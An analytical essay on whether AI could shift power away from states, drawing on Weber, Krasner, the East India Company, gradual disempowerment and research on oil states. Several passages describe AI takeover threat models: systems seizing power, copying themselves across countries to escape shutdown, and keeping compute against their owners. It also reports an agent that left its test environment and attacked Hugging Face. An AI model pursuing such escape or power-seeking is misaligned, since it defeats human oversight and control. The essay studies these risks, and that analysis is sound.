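# Whether a post-human society would shift power from states to AI systems

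## What the claim says and what its terms mean

A post-human society is one in which beings other than present-day humans, such as AI systems or digital minds, do most of the work and thinking that shapes events. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "posthuman" for a being with at least one capacity, in health, cognition or emotion, far beyond what any present human can reach without new technology. By this definition, a sufficiently enhanced person would count, and a machine could too. Whether a whole society is post-human depends on who makes its decisions. If ministry officials draft letters with a chatbot, their society is merely using AI. A society can also depend heavily on machines without being post-human. A bank cannot open without its computers, for example, but its managers still set the lending policy. The society becomes post-human when AI systems do the thinking behind most such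 policies, even if people still sign them.

In 1919 the sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a human community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate force within a territory. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) repeats this as the classic definition and adds that companies have no sovereign territory, wherever they are headquartered. Under Weber's definition, a state can survive considerable crime and private violence as long as people accept it as the body that decides which force is lawful. The phrase "human community" also assumes that a state is made up of humans, which is now in dispute.

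Some writers expect AI to become a second centre of power, meaning an actor that can make decisions hold without another actor's permission. Their claim is a chain of four steps:

1. States run by people now have the final say over territory, law and force.
2. Their position rests on things that only people could supply, such as taxable work, soldiers, officials and consent.
3. AI systems could supply those things, or could act without the state.
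4. Government would therefore change in kind.

The "or" in step 3 joins two different events. In the first, AI supplies the soldiers and the revenue, so a ruler who commands the AI needs the population less. The state may well become stronger, while its people suffer disempowerment, the loss of their ability to influence the institutions that shape their lives (when this happens slowly, it is called "gradual disempowerment"). In the second, AI systems act without anyone's permission, and the state itself loses power. Evidence for one event is not evidence for the other. Step 2 also has exceptions already. A rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing its people's work, depends on its population less than step 2 implies.

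### Two recent statements of the claim

The physicist Anthony Aguirre reached the claim in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by reasoning about competition. A chief executive whose rivals use faster AI advisers has to use them too, and so does a military commander. The advice proves good "over and over again", until the person in charge does little more than approve it. Some systems might also seize power, because power helps with almost any goal. Either way, he wrote, "loss of control by humanity to AI also entails loss of control" of each country by its own government, and he named the United States, China, India, France, Brazil and Russia. On this view, AI companies are taking part, perhaps unintentionally, in the possible overthrow of governments, including their own.

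Aguirre was right to infer that if no person controls the AI, no government does, since governments consist of people. But governments or citizens can lose power without people losing control of AI. A government can lose power to a company whose directors still control their AI, and citizens can lose all influence over a government that still controls its own. Aguirre recognised this elsewhere in the essay, where he warned that a handful of giant companies might take over governments or come under their control.

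The other statement came from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who warned on X on 22 November 2026, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). Wang said that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, was arriving. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If capability then rises very rapidly, the result is an intelligence explosion. A day later he added that "this path is not inevitable" (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026).

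Wang asked the AI industry to change course. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, replied on the news site Common Dreams. He broadly agreed with the warning but objected that Wang had said nothing about Meta slowing down or governments intervening. Fithian wanted democratic government to set the agenda. Their disagreement is already about who has the final say, even without superintelligence.

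Wang's alarm depends on his premise that AI no longer lacks intelligence, only know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. His best evidence was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced the proof two days earlier, after working with Anthropic's model Claude. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* cites a Scientific American report that independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid.

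Measurements of what AI systems can do on their own in late 2026 only partly support the premise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents now complete, unaided, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new tests on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. On tasks that require judgement, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical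 arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported. METR had also concluded on 5 November that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to AI, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task that AI can handle in real research, and OpenAI's 35% figure is consistent with this. Autonomous AI, meaning a system that pursues goals over long periods and acts in the world without a person approving each step, therefore exists for work that takes hours or days, but it often fails. It can also act against its developer's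 wishes: in July an agent running on OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### Power and who might receive it

Power here means the ability to bring about outcomes that others oppose. The political theorist Steven Lukes showed that open contest is only its most visible part. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, use a version of his scheme with three forms. Instrumental power is direct and observable, as when a company lobbies a legislator. Structural power comes from position, as when a firm with a dominant market share shapes the agenda before anyone votes. Discursive power influences what people want and take for granted. To include it, the definition must be extended slightly to cover outcomes that people would have opposed if their wishes had not been changed.

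Srivastava and Bullock give examples of all three forms for states, companies and autonomous AI. These actors match the three possible recipients of power in a post-human society: states that AI has made stronger, the people who own or command AI systems, and the systems themselves.

| Who gains | Instrumental power | Structural power | Discursive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Autonomous weapons that strike from a distance, at less risk to their own troops | Surveillance that makes a population easier to govern | Propaganda fitted to each reader |
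| Owners and commanders of AI | Software that monitors employees | Hold over the data and computing power that the best models need | Customers who come to see constant surveillance of their street as normal |
| AI systems | Trading algorithms that decide on bids and offers | Planning that passes from people to software, so that human judgement counts for less | A public that takes automated decisions to be neutral |

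The bottom row is weaker than the other two. A trading algorithm places its own bids, and Srivastava and Bullock note that high-frequency trading probably played a prominent part in the Flash Crash of 2010, when the Dow Jones index briefly fell by 1,000 points. But a trading firm owns the algorithm, keeps the profit and can switch it off. The examples show people delegating decisions. An AI system would hold power in its own right only if it could keep its resources against its owner's will. The most important of these is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity the system runs on. It might keep these resources by evading its owner or by becoming a legal person, meaning anything that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

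Popular versions of the claim tend not to distinguish AI systems from the people and institutions that control them. In The Korea Times' *AI supremacy*, the venture capitalist Daniel Shin described AI as a new centre of power alongside governments and markets, but the power he described belongs mostly to the companies and states that own the chips, models and data. A recommendation algorithm that steers what people read has influence, but it is not a centre of power because its owner can rewrite it. Some critics deny that AI systems could hold power at all. "The risk isn't the software," the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in reply to the November warnings, as Common Dreams reported; she sees the danger in the people who control it. She also denied that superintelligence is coming. Her point about the owners could hold even if she is wrong about that, since an owner could use a superintelligence,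 just as he could a lesser system, for as long as he could control it.

Control is the ability to set what a system does, to stop it and to change the arrangement later. Formal authority is the legal right to decide, which someone can have without control. Real authority is having one's choice carried out in practice. Aguirre gives the example of a fern whose wishes General Motors must follow under its bylaws. The fern would have formal authority over the company but control nothing. Aguirre thinks people would be in the fern's position with a superintelligence, and says this "approaches a mathematical fact". He relies on Ashby's law of requisite variety, which is roughly that a controller needs as many adjustable settings as the thing it controls has ways to vary.

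That seems too strong. Ministers and shareholders steer organisations far more complicated than they can follow, because they try to control only a few outcomes. Aguirre concedes that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics. A worry about checking remains, because a minister who cannot tell whether even those few outcomes are being met has no real authority, whatever powers the law grants.

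### Which kinds of sovereignty AI threatens

Sovereignty is the usual name for the state's final say, but politicians use the word to mean several things at once. In 1999 the political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished four of these meanings, and Yew and colleagues have applied his list to AI.

Interdependence sovereignty is the ability of public authorities to regulate what crosses their borders, whether information, goods, people or capital. AI services strain it when they send users' data abroad. South Korea's data protection authority investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek over such transfers. Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outsiders from the structures of authority within a territory. A threat to it arose when OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea, contrary to the South Korean government's position. The answer spurred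 Korean efforts to build language models at home. Both threats are real, but they are evidence of power moving between humans, because the outsider in each case is a foreign company with people in charge.

Domestic sovereignty is the organisation of public authority within a state and the effective control that authority exercises. The four-step claim depends on whether states would lose this kind of sovereignty. If AI systems ran the police, the tax office and the power grid, and no minister could redirect them, the state would have lost its domestic sovereignty, even if no foreigner had crossed the border and every law were still in force.

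International legal sovereignty, the mutual recognition of states, looks the safest of the four. Srivastava and Bullock describe states as a cartel that guards its membership. Large technology firms are wealthier than most states, yet none of them can join the United Nations or sign a peace treaty. States' actual control has risen and fallen over more than three centuries, while their claim to ultimate authority has persisted. That persistence offers little reassurance, because a government could keep its UN seat, its flag and its treaties long after its decisions had stopped taking effect.

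Srivastava and Bullock expect technology companies to cooperate and compete with states at the same time, rather than replace them. They point out that a state may govern more effectively by working with private firms than it could alone. A French government commission was gloomier about this dependence, writing that France's lag in AI "undermines our sovereignty". Which view is right depends a good deal on whether the state could change supplier, or do without one, if the firm refused an order. Neither view covers an AI system that pursues goals no government or company chose, a possibility Srivastava and Bullock raise but leave open.

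### Four test questions

To tell whether government has changed in kind, and in whose favour, it helps to ask of each arrangement who makes the rules, who enforces them, who can revise them, and who can leave.

If an asylum office hands its backlog to an AI system, the state is still using a tool, however many thousands of cases the system decides. Parliament makes the rules, human border police carry out the decisions, a court can overturn a ruling, and the minister can cancel the contract. Suppose that years later the judges rely on a similar system to review the rulings, and nobody left in the ministry can process a claim by hand. The law is the same and the police are still human, but the answer to the third question has changed, because the minister still has the right to cancel the contract but can't use it in practice. If the supplier can still alter the system at will, the power has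 moved to the supplier. If the supplier can't, AI systems are a serious candidate for holding that power.

For people, the question about leaving is whether they can move to another country or provider when they dislike the rules. They would have nowhere else to go in the limiting case, which Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the top that nothing can overturn. For an AI system, the question is whether it can get away from the state. If a program runs only in one guarded data centre, anyone who can cut the electricity can stop it, but no government acting alone could stop a program that can copy itself to computers in a dozen countries.

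## How far human institutions control the world today

The four-step claim starts from the premise that states run by people have the final say over territory, law and force. Nobody can measure this authority directly, but there are figures for things that should reflect it, such as government revenue and territory lost to armed groups.

### Revenue, armies, territory and output

Most states can make people hand over a good part of what they produce. Government revenue was 36.3% of output in advanced economies in 2025 and 26.3% in emerging and middle-income ones, according to the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* (2026). Taxes are better evidence of control than total revenue because OECD's *Revenue Statistics* defines them as compulsory and "unrequited", meaning that what taxpayers get back is not normally in proportion to what they pay. In the 38 mostly rich countries of the OECD, taxes averaged 34.1%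 of output in 2024, the highest level on record. The averages elsewhere are lower: 21.7% in Latin America and the Caribbean, 19.7% in Asia and the Pacific, and 16.1% in Africa in 2023, according to OECD's *Income taxes boosted Asia-Pacific tax revenues in 2024* (2026).

Government revenue is a poor measure of whose orders people follow. The IMF puts it at 25.0% of output in both China and Mexico for 2025. Yet organised crime controls about a third of Mexico's territory, according to US government estimates in Hindustan Times' *These Maps Show the Gangs and Guerrillas Ruling More Than 200 Million*. Kuwait's government takes in 78.5% of output, but mostly from oil and investments, so the figure reflects what the state owns more than what it can collect from its people.

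States spent $2,887 billion on their armed forces in 2025, according to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm research institute. That was only 2.5% of world output, so states keep their lead in organised force rather cheaply. They can spend far more when they have to, as Ukraine does, with military spending equal to 40% of its output. Five states account for 58% of the world total and fifteen for 80%. Most of the others could not defend their authority against one of the biggest spenders, and they keep it partly because the biggest spenders leave them alone. Military spending is also a poor guide to how well a state controls its own territory. Somalia's government spent 173% more on its military in 2025 than in 2016, while the Islamist group al-Shabab gradually extended the territory it holds.

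The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) estimates that 74 million people live under the full control of armed groups and another 130 million live in contested areas, together about 2.5% of humanity (*204 million people live in areas controlled or contested by armed groups*, 2025). A year earlier, its total was 210 million (ICRC, 2024). The drop may mean little, because the ICRC has no census of these places. It evaluates its own relations with armed groups every year, as Bamber-Zryd (2025) explains in *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025*. The estimate also doesn't measure how firmly states control the other 97.5%.

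Other groups of people govern places that the state has left. Hindustan Times reported that gangs around the Ecuadorean port of Guayaquil tax local commerce and that the Clan del Golfo, a Colombian cartel, maintains roads. Most such groups do not try to topple the government or join the United Nations.

The largest economies are much larger than the largest companies. The United States produces a little over a quarter of world output and China about a sixth, calculated from SIPRI's figures for each country's military spending and that spending's share of national output. Walmart, for years the company with the highest sales in the world, had sales of $681 billion in the year to January 2025, or 0.6% of world output, and spent about three-quarters of that on buying the goods it sold. Government revenue is a fairer comparison with Walmart's sales, because the US government does not control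 the whole US economy. Federal, state and local governments together took in 30.9% of US output, roughly fourteen times Walmart's sales. A company with a small share of world output can still hold a strong position. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes, by common estimates, about nine in ten of the most advanced chips, though its 2024 sales were less than a thousandth of world output.

### Have markets already taken over?

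In *The Retreat of the State* (1996), Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, argued that states had once been the masters of markets, but that on many crucial issues markets had become the masters of states. She found that telecommunications companies, insurers, the big accountancy firms, cartels and mafias each exercised authority that textbooks reserve for governments. She thought some authority had gone to nobody, because states had stopped doing certain jobs and no one else had taken them on. Record tax revenues do not refute her, because she had noticed that governments were interfering more and more in citizens' daily lives even as they lost real authority, which she regarded as a paradox.

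Later writers have extended the argument to technology. Choucri (2024), in *Power and governance in the age of AI*, argues that large technology companies fill a vacuum online because they perform operations that states cannot, and so come to set rules in their own interest. Katharina Pistor, a law professor at Columbia, goes further in The Korea Times' *The tech brotherhood wants sovereignty*, arguing that a few technology owners are asserting sovereignty over users who cannot leave or make themselves heard. Mark Zuckerberg's attempt to launch a global currency, one of her examples, weakens her case, because regulators in the United States and Europe resisted it and the project sold off its assets in 2022.

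The best reply to Strange is how states act in an emergency. In 2020 governments closed shops and borders by decree, and in advanced economies they raised their spending from 38.4% of output to 46.1% within a year, according to the IMF. Investors lent them the money, but they can also refuse. In 2022 they sold British government bonds after Liz Truss's government announced tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and she resigned within weeks. So Strange was right that "final say" is too strong a phrase for economic policy. But investors have no police powers, and they rely on state courts to enforce their contracts. Most of the authority that governments lost went to firms and investors, so people still hold it.

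### Are states already artificial agents?

In *The Handover* (2023), the Cambridge political theorist David Runciman argues that humans gave up control centuries ago, when they built modern states and corporations. He draws on Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an "artificial man". These bodies outlive their members, owe debts that no individual owes, and reach decisions that may not match what any member wanted. In 2015, for example, the British Treasury used taxpayers' money to pay off the last of its undated bonds, some of which went back to debts from the 1720s that nobody alive had agreed to. If Runciman is right, people are not in charge even now, and a shift to AI would move power from one kind of artificial agent to another.

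A state can act only through its members, and they can refuse, quit or revolt. In August 1991, a group of Soviet ministers and generals seized power in Moscow. They formally commanded the army, the police and the KGB, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed after three days. In 1989, East Germans left their country through Hungary in such numbers that the government lost control over those who stayed.

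This reply has a limit, because an organisation can usually replace one official who refuses. Refusal works only when many people do it at once, and governments go to great lengths to prevent that. Rulers still plan around the possibility, by paying their soldiers on time and holding back orders that they expect troops to disobey. The veto is therefore worth more than its rare use suggests, although Runciman could fairly say that the difficulty of using it reduces its value. Runciman has shown that states often do things none of their members chose, but not that states could do without members. AI matters to the argument because it might allow states to do without them.

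### Does anyone control the world?

Another objection is that people run states but nobody runs the world, because events result from competition that no participant can call off. As Choucri notes, the international system has no central authority. No government decides the total of world military spending, for example, because each sets only its own budget. According to SIPRI, that total has grown for eleven years in a row and was 41% higher in 2025 than in 2016. Japan is buying long-range missiles because it worries about China and North Korea, and Algeria and Morocco are arming largely because of each other.

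The objection to saying that "humanity controls the world" is correct, because no one controls the world economy or an arms race as a whole. But the participants still control their own actions. In 2025 the United States cut its military spending by 7.5%, mainly by giving less military aid to other countries. Spending in the rest of the world rose by 9.2%, but because of the American cut the world total rose by only 2.9%. States have also occasionally agreed on limits, as in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

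So the premise that power would shift from states to AI systems has to be about who can make and reverse decisions in a given place. AI could change that even if the world as a whole is no more under anyone's control than it is now.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company, a private company, once held sovereign powers, which the British state later took back. Elizabeth I chartered it on 31 December 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Charles II let it make war and peace with non-Christian rulers, hold courts and mint coins. In 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II, whose side had lost a battle to the Company the year before, granted it the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and its neighbouring provinces, home to some 20 million people. By 1803 it had an army of about 200,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's own, according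 to the historian William Dalrymple in *The Anarchy* (2019).

By the measures used above, the Company was a state. Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that it had governed like one since the seventeenth century, and that it drew its authority from Asian rulers as well as from the English Crown. Parliament could not revoke a grant from the Mughal emperor, but it could revoke or rewrite the charter, which the Company needed for its monopoly and for its existence in English law. In 1698 Parliament undermined that monopoly by authorising a rival company in return for a loan of £2 million, and the two firms eventually merged.

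The state took the Company's powers back in stages:

- **1773:** The Company was close to bankruptcy. Parliament lent it £1.4 million, placed a governor-general over its Indian territories and required it to show ministers its correspondence.
- **1784:** A Board of Control, which answered to the government, gained the power to overrule the directors on war, revenue and administration.
- **1813 and 1833:** Parliament ended the monopoly on trade with India, and then the Company's trade altogether. The Company went on governing India on Britain's behalf.
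- **1858:** After much of the Company's Bengal army had rebelled and British forces had crushed the rising, the Crown took over the government of India and the Company's troops.

For much of this time ministers had formal but not real authority. The act of 1784 declared schemes of conquest in India contrary to the nation's wishes and honour. But letters took months to arrive, and Governor-General Richard Wellesley conquered a large part of the subcontinent between 1798 and 1805. Britain recalled him but kept the territory he had taken.

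Despite its size, the Company's army never fought for the Company's independence, because the Company and its officers depended on Britain. The directors and most of the shareholders lived there, where a court could reach them and their property, and the officers expected to retire there. The Royal Navy commanded the sea route that brought recruits and carried the profits home. In 1859, after the Crown had taken over the Company's European soldiers without paying them a new enlistment bounty, some 10,000 of them demanded their discharge and went home without fighting for the Company.

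Other company-states ended in similar ways. The Dutch government took over the bankrupt Dutch East India Company in 1796 and let its charter lapse. The Hudson's Bay Company gave up its territory in North America for £300,000, and Canada took possession in 1870. Nobody had asked the Métis who lived there, and they rebelled. Indians had no more say in the transfer of 1858, so a state can regain control from a company without the people it governs gaining any.

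Parliament's levers would carry over to an AI system very unevenly.

| Lever | How Britain used it on the Company | What it could do to an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Renewed the charter on stricter terms | Constrain a system that needs to own property or sign contracts, but not one that works through human fronts or ignores the law |
| Money | Lent £1.4 million in return for supervision | Cut off a system that depends on paying customers or banks |
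| Leaders | Recalled governors and put one, Warren Hastings, on trial | Put pressure on the developer's executives, which helps only if they still control the system |
| Members | Took the officers and soldiers into the Crown's service | Perhaps nothing, if the workforce consists of copies of one model with the same goals |
| Supplies | Commanded the sea route and sent its own regiments | Cut the electricity, if the system runs where the state can reach it |
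| Compensation | Paid shareholders a guaranteed dividend and then bought them out | Offer a deal, if the system wants something the state can give |

Cutting off supplies is the most promising of these, because every AI system runs on hardware in some country. Britain probably controlled the Company best through its members, who were Britons with families and ambitions at home, and this is the means of control most likely to be missing with AI systems. Britain also had 85 years, from 1773 to 1858, to make mistakes and correct them. The Company could expand only as fast as it could ship officers and train recruits, whereas a program can copy itself in minutes if it finds computers to run on.

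### The weakest premise that will do

At present, no decision about territory, law or force lasts unless many people carry it out, and across most of the inhabited world a state organises those people. The premise that human institutions control the world today requires only this, not that anyone directs world events or that states always prevail over markets and cartels. Nuclear weapons are a borderline case, since a few dozen people could launch a devastating strike, but it takes thousands to keep the missiles working.

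That modest premise is enough for the four-step claim, whose second and third steps depend on whether AI could supply what only people supply now. It holds as long as rulers cannot do without people, even if people use their position badly or are not free. It also lowers the stakes somewhat. Humanity has never directed the world, so the "loss of control by humanity" that Aguirre warns of would be the loss of a veto that people seldom manage to use together.

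The modest premise also rules out some of the evidence that writers offer for the claim. When a cartel takes over a port, or bond investors force out a prime minister, power moves from a government to people who, like the government, depend on other people. Government would change in kind only if the new holder of power could manage without other people.

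## What happens when states no longer need people's work

A state that could raise money, keep order and apply its laws without the work of most of its people would have much less reason to keep them content. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could put states in this position. Most earlier writing about loss of control imagined AI systems suddenly seizing power or coordinating to betray people. The paper describes a slower process that could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

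### The dependence argument

People influence institutions deliberately, as when they vote or boycott a company, but they also do so without intending to. A government that lets its workers go hungry or uneducated collects less tax and fields weaker soldiers, so it has a reason to feed and teach them even if nobody can vote it out. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

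States need people's work most obviously for the tax revenue it brings in. Workers' pay has made up about 60% of American output for more than a century, and most governments depend heavily on taxing wages. A finance minister who wants more revenue in twenty years therefore has to care about schools and health. If AI systems do most of the work, the minister can tax the profits from AI instead, and the government loses less revenue when schools decline.

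The need for soldiers and police restrains a government in two ways. If it treats the population they come from too badly, they may overthrow it or let others do so. Individual units can also refuse an order, as the KGB's Alpha unit did in Moscow in 1991. Machines have no families among the protesters, and AI surveillance might let the police stop a protest before people gather.

States also need people to write, interpret and apply the law, and those people use their judgement. A tax inspector may give a struggling shop more time to pay, whereas software could enforce the rule on every shop the same day. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that laws drafted by AI could become too complex for anyone to use without an AI's help.

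States would have strong reasons to make the change anyway. They would face the pressure from rivals that Aguirre described, and AI clerks may eventually cost less than human ones. A nervous ruler may prefer AI officials mainly because they do not build a following of their own, as long as someone controls them.

A ruler's need for people gives them influence over him only where coercing them is expensive. Planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers but gave them no say in anything, because the planters could afford to force them to work.

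### A worked example

Suppose people demand a concession, such as a pension or an elected council, that would cost a ruler 20. If he ignores them, they stop working and he loses the 80 in revenue their work brings. He can also send in troops, which costs 30 and gets everyone back to work. He concedes because that is the cheapest option.

If AI does most of the work and people's work brings the ruler only 10, their strike costs him less than the concession would, so he ignores them. If automated forces then cut the cost of repression to 5, he represses them, because crushing their strike costs him less than enduring it.

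| Situation | Cost of conceding | Cost of ignoring | Cost of repressing | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work, human troops | 20 | 80 | 30 | Concede |
| AI does most of the work, human troops | 20 | 10 | 30 | Ignore |
| AI does most of the work, automated forces | 20 | 10 | 5 | Repress |
| People do the work, automated forces | 20 | 80 | 5 | Repress |

The most that people can extract from this ruler is the revenue they can withhold or the cost of forcing them back to work, whichever is smaller. That is 30 in the first row, 10 in the second and 5 in the other two. People in the bottom row are as productive as ever, but they can extract only 5 because forcing them back to work costs so little. This suggests that protecting jobs may not be enough to solve the problem.

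Elections change the figures. Suppose a ruler who ignores the voters also loses office, which is worth 100 to him. He then loses 110 by ignoring them, even when AI does nearly all the work, so he concedes unless he can cancel the election at a loss of 20 or less. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revenue and force together, but in a working democracy easy repression looks like the much greater danger.

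The example also leaves out goodwill. If AI has multiplied a ruler's treasury many times, he might pay the 20 without noticing it. People could then live very comfortably, but they would have no way to object if he or his successor stopped paying.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a condition in which people keep or increase their wealth while their share of influence shrinks. They might live on investments or a basic income in a country with little crime and excellent public services. They would still vote, but AI systems would draft and carry out most policy, and protests would no longer threaten anyone. Indigenous peoples in North America are in a partly similar position. Their cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but they remain marginal in the states around them.

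In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms. Firms run by AI could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable even as total output rises sharply, though entertainment might stay cheap. A state that no longer needed its people might treat them as a security risk.

One objection is that firms need customers, since consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI operations could absorb a growing share of what the economy makes, for instance by building ever more data centres for other AI systems. That is possible but speculative. Firms usually have owners who want to spend the profits, so the remaining customers might instead be very rich people.

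Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the economy, culture and the state could correct one another in the way that governments regulate companies or public opinion restrains governments. One system's influence on another can harm people as easily as help them. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to sway both legislators and the public. Solving a problem in one system can also shift it to another. If the state supports everyone whom AI has put out of work, they come to depend on the state, which gains power over them. Firms, governments and individuals also all have reasons to replace people with AI, so all three systems could weaken at once.

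Governments did eventually tax cigarettes and ban much of the advertising, and smoking fell. But that correction relied on doctors, journalists and voters whom nobody could yet replace, which is why the simultaneous weakening is the most troubling part of the argument. Even so, the argument does not show that the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegating authority amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic way of taking it back.

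### War, conscription and the vote

The historical case for the dependence argument rests largely on the sociologist Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), which compares how European rulers paid for war across a thousand years. Rulers needed money, food and men for their armies. The people who had these things resisted giving them up, so rulers granted parliaments, courts and, much later, pensions in return for their cooperation. The terms varied a great deal. Dutch rulers had to bargain with the merchants who held the money. Russian rulers, with little trade to tax, took men and grain by force and let landlords keep the peasants as serfs. Both needed resources for war, but many of the people who supplied them gained a say only in the Dutch case. Tilly's evidence is comparative history, not a statistical test, and it fits the worked example better than it fits the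 simple claim that need brings rights.

Mass armies seem to have given ordinary men more bargaining power. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), by Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, models an elite that needs conscripts to fight hard. If the conscripts don't believe its promise of a share of the nation's income, the elite has to give them the vote as a guarantee. This fits Britain's reform of 1918 well. Parliament raised the electorate from about 8 million to about 21 million, gave servicemen the vote at 19 instead of 21, and took it away from most conscientious objectors for five years. The model fits Prussia badly, because Prussia had conscription from 1814 yet until 1918 weighted votes for its parliament by the tax each man paid. It also doesn't explain why New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime and with no intention of conscripting them.

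The period after armies shrank is closer to the question about AI. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014). Railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century, and precise long-range weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and France called up its last conscripts in 2001, and neither country took the vote from anyone. People can evidently keep a right after the need that helped them win it has gone. Other concessions lasted less well. *Taxing the Rich* (2016), by Scheve and Stasavage, argues that mass mobilisation for war had justified very high taxes on top incomes, which governments have since cut. In both cases states still needed people as workers and taxpayers, so neither outcome tests what would happen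 if that need ended too.

### Oil states

Rentier states come closer to a test, because their governments already live on income that few of their people produce. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested whether fuel exports, as a share of output, predicted how democratic a state was five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10 (most democratic). It used 2,183 country-year observations from 113 states between 1971 and 1997, and controlled for income, religion, OECD membership, the year and the country's earlier score. Each extra percentage point of fuel exports was associated with a score 0.035 points lower, which comes to about 1.6 points for Kuwait, where fuel exports were 46% of output. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect.

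Ross proposed three explanations. First, oil money lets a government keep taxes low, buy support and stop independent groups from forming. Second, it pays for police and soldiers. Third, it brings growth without the schooling and skilled jobs that help people to organise. The first two are close to the dependence argument. The political scientist John Waterbury doubted the link between taxation and democracy, at least in the Middle East, where he found that heavy taxes had provoked revolts but no pressure for democracy.

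It is hard to isolate oil's effect by comparing countries with each other, since Kuwait differs from Denmark in much more than oil. A fixed-effects test deals with this by comparing each country only with itself at other dates. When Ross ran one, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect, as he acknowledged in a footnote. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) later used much longer historical datasets to follow countries over time. It found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule, and many of its tests even suggested that resources had helped democracy.

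Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that this long record mixes two eras. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry, and on Andersen and Ross's reading of the same data, oil hindered moves to democracy only after that. The size of the effect remains in doubt. In *Oil and Democracy in Russia*, Treisman found that in countries with an established oil industry, even large increases in mineral income have only a minor effect on the political regime.

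The comparison within countries matters more for AI, because AI income would arrive in countries that already have laws and parties. Haber and Menaldo's result is therefore a serious problem for any claim that a government turns on its people once it can fund itself without taxing them. Even the studies that find oil harms democracy mostly find that it helps autocrats stay in power, and they offer little evidence that it destroys established democracies. Norway, for example, was a democracy long before it produced oil and remains one.

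In the usual definition of a rentier state, such as an oil state, the income comes from abroad and goes directly to the government. Profits from AI go to companies first, and companies can shift them to countries with low taxes. Unless its government owns the AI or taxes it successfully, an AI-funded state is more like an oil state before it nationalised its oil.

Oil states still need people to pump the oil and enforce orders. The shah of Iran spent much of his oil wealth on his army, but strikes by oil workers had stopped exports by the end of 1978, and in February 1979 his generals declared the army neutral. AI might have removed both of the weaknesses that brought him down. In this respect, AI could reduce a state's need for people further than oil wealth does.

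The Gulf state of Qatar depends almost entirely on foreigners, who make up more than nine in ten of its workers, yet they have no say in its government. Employers can replace migrants who strike, and the state can deport them. Work therefore gives people influence only if they are hard to replace. They could lose much of that influence well before AI did every job, as soon as it could fill in for anyone who stopped work.

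### Automated police and soldiers

Governments that use repression have always risked that the people who carry it out will refuse. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues matched Chinese local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems with records of local protests. Unrest led officials to buy more of these systems, and the purchases reduced later unrest. AI made repression easier, but human police still had to make the arrests and could still refuse.

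A fully automated force would still need engineers, technicians and commanders, but perhaps only thousands of them, where an army now needs hundreds of thousands of soldiers. A ruler could choose such a small group for their loyalty, pay them well and watch them closely. But the ruler would also face a new risk, because anyone who captured the command system would control the whole force at once, without having to win it over unit by unit like a human army.

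The number of people who can stop an order is therefore a better warning sign than the number of robots. A country with thousands of drones could still require many independent officers to approve their use against a crowd, while a country that keeps most of its human police could give a single office the power to override them.

### Would people resist?

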